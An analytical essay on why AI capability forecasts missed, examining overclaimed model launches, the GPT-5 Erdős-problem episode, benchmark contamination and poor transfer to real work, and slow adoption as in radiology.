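The amount by which a launch exceeded the facts is the sum of the overclaim (the advertised result minus what the company believed) and the overestimate (what the company believed minus the measured result). Suppose a company advertises a test score of 90% and outsiders measure 70%. Outsiders see the same 20-point gap whatever the company's staff believed. If the staff believed 70%, the gap is all overclaim, and if they believed 90%, it is all overestimate. If they believed 60%, the company overclaimed by 30 points while underestimating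 its own model by 10.

Exaggerated launches belong in a count of the public's surprises, because customers who trusted the 90% figure are surprised downward whatever the staff believed. The argument about unknowing deployment depends on what developers believe, so a launch is relevant evidence only if the company believed its own claims.

### Four launches that outsiders took apart

| Launch | What the company claimed or implied | What outsiders found |
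|---|---|---|
| Gemini video, Google, December 2023 | Gemini could follow live video and speech and reply at once | Google had given it still images and typed prompts |
| Devin, Cognition, March 2024 | An AI software engineer could complete paid freelance jobs | In the video, Devin did not do what the client had asked, and fixed errors in code it had written itself |
| Reflection 70B, HyperWrite, September 2024 | The best open model in the world | Testers could not reproduce its scores with the published files |
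| Llama 4 Maverick, Meta, April 2025 | Second place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes | Meta had entered a special chat version, and the version it released ranked 32nd |

In one scene of Google's Gemini demonstration, the model seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent hand movements. In the prompt Google later published, Gemini received all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. Google's staff chose the images and typed the prompts, so they knew that Gemini was not following a live conversation. The demonstration was therefore an overclaim that involved little or no overestimate. It was also a poor guide to later progress, because OpenAI gave ChatGPT users live video conversation a year later.

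Cognition's launch of Devin included a weak claim in a video and a sound benchmark result, so the video's faults did not justify dismissing the whole launch. Carl Brown, a programmer who reviews such demonstrations on YouTube, explained those faults. Cognition also reported that Devin had fixed 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, about seven times the 1.96% fixed by the best earlier system that worked unaided.

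Reflection 70B is harder to classify. A month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, said a bug in the scoring code had inflated the model's MATH score, and revised it from 79.7% to 70.8%. If the bug was the only cause, the developers had sincerely overestimated their model. Some users suspected that the online version was secretly passing questions to Anthropic's Claude, but Chaudhary denied this.

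People inside Meta may have believed different things about Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when the model was released, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its results "were fudged a little bit" and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. If LeCun is right, some staff were overclaiming, while Zuckerberg was overestimating the model. The difference matters for safety because the people who approve a release are often not the ones who tested the model.

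### GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject, and he had posted a picture of the Death Star the evening before the launch. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Marcus as saying that OpenAI had sold the model "basically, as AGI" and that it wasn't the "quantum leap" people had been led to expect. Marcus also mainly blamed GPT-5 for a fall in share prices that took $1 trillion off the S&P 500, though Lichtenberg mentions another cause, a survey that found 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing.

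Altman told reporters at the launch that GPT-5 still lacked an important ability, which was to keep learning after release, so "sold as AGI" is too strong. When he admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up", he meant the rollout. The company had removed an older model that many users liked, and a fault in the software that decides how much reasoning each question needs made GPT-5 answer badly on its first day. Neither problem is evidence of what the model could do when used competently.

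METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, longer than any earlier model's and roughly on trend, so it hardly surprised anyone who had extended METR's curve. It was a downward surprise for people who expected a leap. Users had already received much of the improvement since GPT-4 through OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, so the step to GPT-5 looked small.

The best evidence of a sincere overestimate comes from before GPT-5's launch. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that Microsoft had expected GPT-5 around mid-2024, and that at least two large training runs had fallen short of what OpenAI's researchers hoped for. The developers expected too much of their own models, which is the pattern sceptics describe, but the researchers discovered the shortfall before they released anything.

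### The Erdős episode

Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them. By October 31, 2025, it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how an accurate claim became a false one that October. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, first wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that it had done the same for ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and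 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "embarrassing".

Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. If so, he sincerely but briefly overestimated what GPT-5 had done. Bubeck had posted a similar claim and later said he had been misunderstood. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe him, and The Decoder argued that Bubeck knew what the model had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". Bubeck's earlier post shows that he knew these were old solutions, so he wasn't overestimating the model. But he had also said so publicly in that post, which makes it less likely that he meant to deceive anyone.

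The search itself was a real achievement. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke describe giving GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem labeled open and telling it to look for a solution anyway. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. One solution was a brief side remark in a 1961 paper, with most of the work behind it in an earlier paper in German. Another was in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, which the two mathematicians combined with suggestions from three online commenters to solve the problem.

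Weil's false announcement was good evidence that OpenAI checked its announcements poorly, but it hardly helped predict what the company's next models would do. Some critics nonetheless treated it as evidence about the technology. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that GPT-5 had passed off scraped answers as its own. But GPT-5 had supplied references, and Weil had presented them as new solutions.

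*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also describes a sincere overestimate that did not come from marketing. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was the same as Alon's, but it had not cited him. The two experts had briefly credited the model with an original proof because they did not know of Alon's result, a mistake close to the one Weil said he had made.

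### Reactions to the real results of 2026

In the same collection, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that AI was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Erdős believed the number of pairs could be only slightly higher than the number of points, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

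Journalists judged the announcement partly by the previous one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* called it a test of OpenAI's credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* pointed out that, after earlier missteps, OpenAI had published outside mathematicians' validation with the result. Bloom was one of those mathematicians. He and several colleagues soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's conjectures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Harvard Department of Statistics (2026) announced that Sellke, whose accurate post Weil had misread, was on the OpenAI team behind the discovery.

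The earlier embarrassment therefore seems to have led OpenAI to offer better evidence, without stopping mathematicians from accepting a correct result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the result as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had done it alone. Bubeck, one of the people sceptics had accused of hype in October, had underestimated his own company's models by the spring, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of such a discovery would have been laughable even "a month ago".

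By August, critics were complaining more about OpenAI's conduct than about whether its claims were true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), a mathematician argued that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. The company replied that it took responsibility for its results being correct.

### The 722 manuscripts

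On October 6, 2026, about a year after the Erdős posts, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14, for example by repairing proofs or correcting statements.

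The withdrawals resemble the 2025 retreat only superficially. Weil's claim was wrong about all ten problems, whereas OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts and revised another 1.9%. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had already warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors. OpenAI therefore neither overclaimed nor was surprised when a few results turned out to be wrong.

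OpenAI also disclosed how often the model had failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. The Gemini and Devin videos included no such figure, so viewers couldn't tell whether a success had taken one attempt or a thousand. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

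The harshest reaction came from an association of professional mathematicians that wants to protect mathematics from AI. It said nobody had asked for this work, called the mass release a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but it did not dispute the results. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence had advised OpenAI on the release. Its nine unpaid members, including Gowers, formed the independent group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. Their immediate task was to help the company release a large number of significant results, so the group probably formed more because of the volume of results than because of the Erdős episode.

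These results also provide some evidence of what OpenAI expected in private. It began training the model on August 28. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, OpenAI admits that the pace of the model's progress surprised its own mathematicians. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that it heard rumours on September 1 that someone had resolved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours and a "step change" in its model's performance led it to test the model on all the open ones. Its agents resolved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. A company that confidently expected this would hardly have waited for a rumour before trying. The order of events is stronger evidence than OpenAI's statement, because professing surprise is also good publicity.

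### Launches that companies undersold

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview". Within two weeks Altman called it "incredibly limited" and warned people against relying on it for anything important. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Staff had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*.

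The bets are a rare record of what people inside a company expected. They were about the number of users, and even the highest was at least ten times too low. Programmers had been able to use similar models for months, so the demand for ChatGPT was a much larger surprise than its capability.

Companies also have reasons to play down dangerous things a model can do or be made to do. Sherwood News reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's built-in restrictions. Anthropic played down the problem and said that other leading models might have it too. That may well have been true, but saying so may also have served the company's interests.

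### A record that would separate the two

OpenAI has published one small example of the record that would settle these questions. Before it finished training GPT-4, its researchers registered predictions of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. According to the company's 2023 technical report, they fitted a curve to smaller models, the largest of which had used a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

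−mean(log p) = α × C^(−k)

Here p is the model's success rate on a problem, C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are positive constants. The left side falls towards zero as success becomes certain. The researchers sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were close for nearly all of them. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted, which was a downward surprise. The researchers also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

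The record would be more complete if staff forecast a new model's abilities three times: before training, after training but before testing, and on launch day. Comparing the first forecast with the test results would show how well developers predict what training will produce. Comparing the second with the same results would show how well they judge a finished system. The difference between the third forecast and the company's public claims would show how much the company exaggerated.

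The company could publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast file before the launch and keep the forecasts themselves secret until afterward. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Engineers and executives should forecast separately, since LeCun's account of Llama 4 suggests that they can believe very different things about the same model. The list of abilities should include dangerous ones, which companies have reason to play down, as well as those the company hopes to sell. Otherwise the record would mostly cover abilities that companies have reason to exaggerate.

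## How far high test scores carry over to real work

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on short programming problems fairly accurately, but even a correct prediction of a score doesn't show how much useful work a model can do. Most of the upward surprises since 2021 were about test scores, so their importance depends on how well high scores carry over to real work.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on text from across the internet, which can include published test questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

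In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether high scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems, carry over to similar new problems. They commissioned GSM1k, a set in the same style and of the same difficulty, and gave both to leading models. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. The most advanced models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

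Another method is to change the numbers in existing questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this raised the rate of logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but by only about one point for GPT-4o. Two other small models made slightly fewer logical errors on the altered questions.

Some estimates of contamination are much larger. *DCR* (2025) calculates a contamination risk for each model and reduces its score accordingly:

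adjusted score = raw score × (1 − risk)

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a raw score of 59.5% on GSM8k and a risk of 36.1%, which gave an adjusted score of 38.0%. Yet the study that changed the numbers in the questions found a gap of only about one point for the same model. That study counted only logical errors, not arithmetic mistakes, but the two results are still hard to reconcile if the adjustment measures what the model would lose on fresh questions. The model may have seen some questions that it could also have solved unaided.

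Contamination remains a concern with newer models. Epoch AI tests them on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that people have written about at length. As a check, its researchers also used the sequel, which launched in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, with top human players winning about 95% of games, compared with 85% in the original. Even so, the result would be surprising if the model relied mainly on what it had read about the first game.

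### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on many problems like those in the test, even if none of the test questions leak. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In a related case, Meta prepared for the test instead of for ordinary use by entering a special chat version of Llama 4 in a public ranking.

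A matched test like GSM1k can't show whether high scores carry over to real work. A model drilled on school word problems would do similarly well on the original test and the matched one, even if it couldn't handle the arithmetic in a real set of accounts. A score that rises faster than the quality of the model's work outside the test would be a sign of this problem. Programming offers the best chance to check for it, because professionals already review each other's code before using it.

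### Tidy tasks and lenient graders

Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can grade, so they usually remove anything vague. The model gets a clear description and the relevant files, and it doesn't have to find out what the client wants. SWE-bench Verified is more realistic than most because it uses problems that people fixed in public software projects. But its automatic grader only checks whether the new code passes certain tests, while the people who maintain a project also care whether they can understand and extend the code.

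According to The Decoder, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 contributions by AI agents, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. An unsigned summary on daily.dev lists poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program among the reasons, but some of the code also failed at its main purpose.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent. To avoid counting this against the AI, METR also had them judge human-written code and used the result to adjust the AI figures. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of human contributions that had in fact been good enough for the project, and 35% of AI contributions, the adjusted AI rate is 35/70, or 50%.

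The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their code after criticism, which human contributors normally can. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they could do. According to the daily.dev summary, there is also weaker evidence that acceptance by maintainers improved more slowly than benchmark scores, as would happen if training targeted the benchmark.

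### Experienced programmers with and without AI

The maintainers judged finished code, so their reviews don't show whether AI saves programmers time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of SWE-bench Verified.

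Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, recounts that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. These were written forecasts about real work by people who knew the field, so the result is one of the clearest downward surprises on record.

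A simple model shows how an AI that often succeeds can still slow an expert down. Suppose a developer would need H minutes to do a task alone, and spends r minutes instructing the AI and checking its answer. The answer is usable with probability q, and otherwise the developer does the task alone. The average time is

r + (1 − q) × H

If a task takes H minutes without AI, trying AI first takes r minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability q, then AI saves time on average only if q is greater than r/H. When H is 60, r is 30 and q is 40%, the task takes an average of 66 minutes, 10% longer than without AI, because failed attempts have to be redone by hand. If q rises to 70%, the average falls to 48 minutes, a saving of 20%. People who know a project well work quickly, so H is small for them and the AI has to succeed more often to save them time. The same AI could still help a newcomer, who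 would take longer to do the task alone.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The true saving may have been larger, because developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up rather than risk having to do them unaided. Many also ran several agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation,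 since the withheld tasks were probably of this kind. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. The trial that found a slowdown was under way in March 2025. It involved different people and measured speed rather than the value of work, but it is still a good reason to discount the survey estimates. METR's staff gave lower figures than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

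### Medical advice from chatbots

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), an Oxford-led trial, compared models' medical knowledge with how well members of the public could use it. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

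| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Participants often left out details the model needed, and they did not always pick the right suggestion from its answer. Simulated conversations in which AI models played the patient did not predict how badly real ones would go.

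The gap of about 60 points in identifying medical conditions is not strictly a gap in capability, because a nurse who knew which details to mention might have got close to the models' own score. But anyone who expected a model with a score of 94.9% to help a worried person at home overestimated the product. The models were mediocre at choosing what action to take even when they had all the facts, so bad conversations explain less of the failure there.

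The trial used models from 2024, and newer chatbots might ask better questions, so it can't show how the public would do with the models of late 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that an exam supplying every relevant fact can't measure how well a model gets those facts from a person.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft's October 2026 study, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), does require the AI to gather facts. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with limited information, then asks questions and orders tests before it commits to a diagnosis. Several simulated doctors propose explanations, argue about them and weigh the likely value of each test against its cost.

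The study used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and also tested the system on emergency cases from American hospitals. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
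| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In an earlier version of the study in 2025, 21 British and American doctors scored 19.9% while Microsoft barred them from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Allowing references in the newer study cut the AI's advantage from almost four times the physicians' score to a little over twice. The physicians were also generalists, whereas a specialist or a team would usually handle cases this hard in a hospital. The study therefore shows that the AI is much better than a lone generalist, but not how it compares with the care such patients would normally get.

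The simulation also leaves out most of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. A written case contains accurate answers to the AI's questions, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. A doctor using the system would probably handle this better than a member of the public, but someone still has to examine the patient and decide what to report.

The journal's cases are unusual by design, so they can't show how often a system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a system detects 90% of those who have it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would raise about 21 alarms, and about one would be correct. A test that included only people with rare diseases would measure the 90% detection rate but none of the 20 or so false alarms. The emergency cases are more typical,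 which makes them a useful check on this problem, and the AI still had a large lead on them.

The simulation also didn't measure whether patients got better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes describes the study as planned, while 박 reports that it has begun. Until the study produces results, the 83% score is strong evidence that the system can reason from a good written record, but only moderate evidence of how well it would work on a ward.

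### When scores are too low

A score can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks and found that some tests were designed to check one particular change to a program, so they could reject a correct solution that worked differently. Some task descriptions also did not match the tests used to grade solutions.

Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's tests, but maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions. That leaves acceptable solutions to 40% of the tasks. If the tests also wrongly fail one good solution in ten, the 40% represents only nine tenths of the good solutions, and the true figure is

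0.40 / 0.90 = 44%

With these numbers, correcting for tests that reject good solutions adds four points to the score, while correcting for lenient grading subtracts 40. The two corrections would cancel out only if the tests rejected half of all good solutions.

Poor elicitation can make a bigger difference. GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark rose well above the official record once it could run code, and agents did better on the Remote Labor Index when testers gave them more time and software. A tester who stops a model too early, as GPT-6 Astra did in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI, will record a failure even if the model needed only a little more time to finish.

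Epoch AI's test may also understate how much AI can contribute in an office. Each model had one attempt and no human help, whereas an employee normally gets comments on a first draft. Such a test measures whether AI can replace a worker, and a model that fails it could still be a valuable assistant.

### Whether transfer had improved by late 2026

AI was doing more useful work by late 2026 than in early 2025, most clearly in programming. Epoch AI examined how much each person contributed per day to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. OpenAI had merged this code, whereas half of the test-passing code in METR's review would not have been merged. However, the models may not be good at estimating human effort.

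Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

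Outsiders can't fully check METR's later estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Work that depends on judgement has improved less. Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, a workspace, and about the same background a new employee would get. The models did best on coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, despite having many examples to follow. METR's researchers had a similar experience with AI evaluations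 that models designed for them.

In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, which is real progress, but they are one of the easiest parts of the job.

None of this proves that transfer has improved. If a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% while the share of acceptable work rises from 20% to 40%, the AI has become twice as useful, but half of its apparent successes are still unusable. METR's merge review ends in late 2025, so it can't show whether the unusable share of apparent successes has changed since. Transfer seems good in mathematics, where models with high scores went on to solve open problems. It seems moderate and perhaps improving in programming, and still poor in research design.

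### What failed transfer does to past surprises

Poor transfer would make the upward surprises illusory only if practical ability had stayed the same while scores rose. The best MATH score rose about sevenfold within a year, so transfer would have had to fall to about a seventh of its earlier level. Contamination of the size found with GSM1k, at most 8%, is far too small to explain such a drop.

A surprise can also shrink without disappearing. Let f be the forecast score, s the actual score and T the fraction of the score that carries over to real work. Someone who treated a score as a direct measure of useful ability expected f and got T × s, so the result was still better than expected if

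T > f / s

The table applies this to some of the earlier forecasts.

| Benchmark and date of forecast | Forecast | Result | Transfer needed for an upward surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 25% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | 84% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 76% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (expert panel) | 31% | 40.7% | 76% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 (expert panel) | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | 59% |

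If only half of each score carried over, as in METR's merge review, MATH would be the only upward surprise left. The downward surprise on SWE-bench would grow, because a score of 80.9% would mean about 40% acceptable code, and forecasters had expected 88%. But the one-half figure comes from programming, and there is little reason to apply it to mathematics, where a correct proof is useful even if it is ugly. Every result in the table would also still have surprised upward those forecasters who had always expected poor transfer. Poor transfer therefore shrinks many of the surprises and could reverse the modest ones, but it doesn't account for the largest.

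Researchers could settle how much to subtract from test scores by testing each new model, in the same month, on an unpublished benchmark and on a random sample of recent jobs from the same profession. The model would have the same tools and time for both, and professionals would grade its work alongside human work without knowing which was which. Researchers should also give some of the jobs to people working alone and to people working with the model, since the METR and Oxford trials show that a model's own score can't predict how much it helps its users.

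Forecasters would have to predict both the benchmark score and the result on professional work. If they underestimated the score but predicted the professional result correctly, they would have been surprised only by how well AI did on the test, whereas underestimating both would mean AI was more capable than they expected. Repeating the comparison with every major model would also show whether test performance is carrying over to real work more than before or developers are just getting better at passing tests.

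## Whether the missed forecasts were about capability or about adoption

An AI system can do real work well and still change little if few people use it. Many forecasts combine what AI will be able to do with how quickly people will adopt it, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Four quantities that forecasts mix

A forecast about AI can concern what a system can do, how much people use it, what they pay for it, or what it does to output and jobs. These affect one another, but they can change at very different rates.

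In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made the assisted hours about 25% more productive. At the top of the range,

3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

If better models had doubled the gain in the hours people spent using AI, but people had used it no more than before, the total gain would still have been only 1.75%. A small effect on the economy is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do.

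AI use has since grown faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, most of them thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### AI as normal technology

The 2024 figures come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects.

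*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process by which AI changes society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and society slowly reorganises around them. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the example of LLMs leading to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps.

Each stage has its own causes of delay. Products have to become reliable, which takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Firms then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, and the benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

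Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays even if capabilities advance quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, since they had never predicted that models would stop improving. They also point out that people don't necessarily use a feature just because it is available. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

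Their argument therefore can't show that people have overestimated capability, and rapid progress in mathematics doesn't refute it. They admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, but they also make some riskier predictions about capability, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

One of their examples is a failure of capability more than a case of slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but once hospitals had adopted it, it missed two thirds of cases. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in warning the doctor.

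### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and said that people should stop training radiologists. He added that "it might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice about training, which also depended on how hospitals work.

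The advice was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 open positions in May 2026. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* adds that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025. The US government expects employment in the field to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

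Radiologists train for six or seven years after medical school, so anyone who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 and avoided the specialty would otherwise have joined the profession from about 2022, during a severe shortage.

Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He says that faster and cheaper reading leads hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. Most radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis.

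A rough calculation shows how demand can outweigh automation. Suppose AI halves the time spent reading each scan, other work per scan stays the same, and the number of scans rises by 25%, as American caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025. The total work, compared with before, is

(2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) × 1.25 = 1.04

Radiologists would have 4% more work. Even an AI that read scans perfectly would not have replaced them in much of the American system, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician does the final read.

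The best evidence on reading scans comes from Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases compiled by a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists got 83% right and the best general-purpose model got about 30%. By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, above the trainees' 45% (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

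A second version in 2026 used 200 cases and gave full points for a confident correct answer, deducted as many for a confident wrong one, and gave zero for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best model was almost level with the radiologists. Much of the gap in scores came from models that guessed when they should have left the case to a person. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

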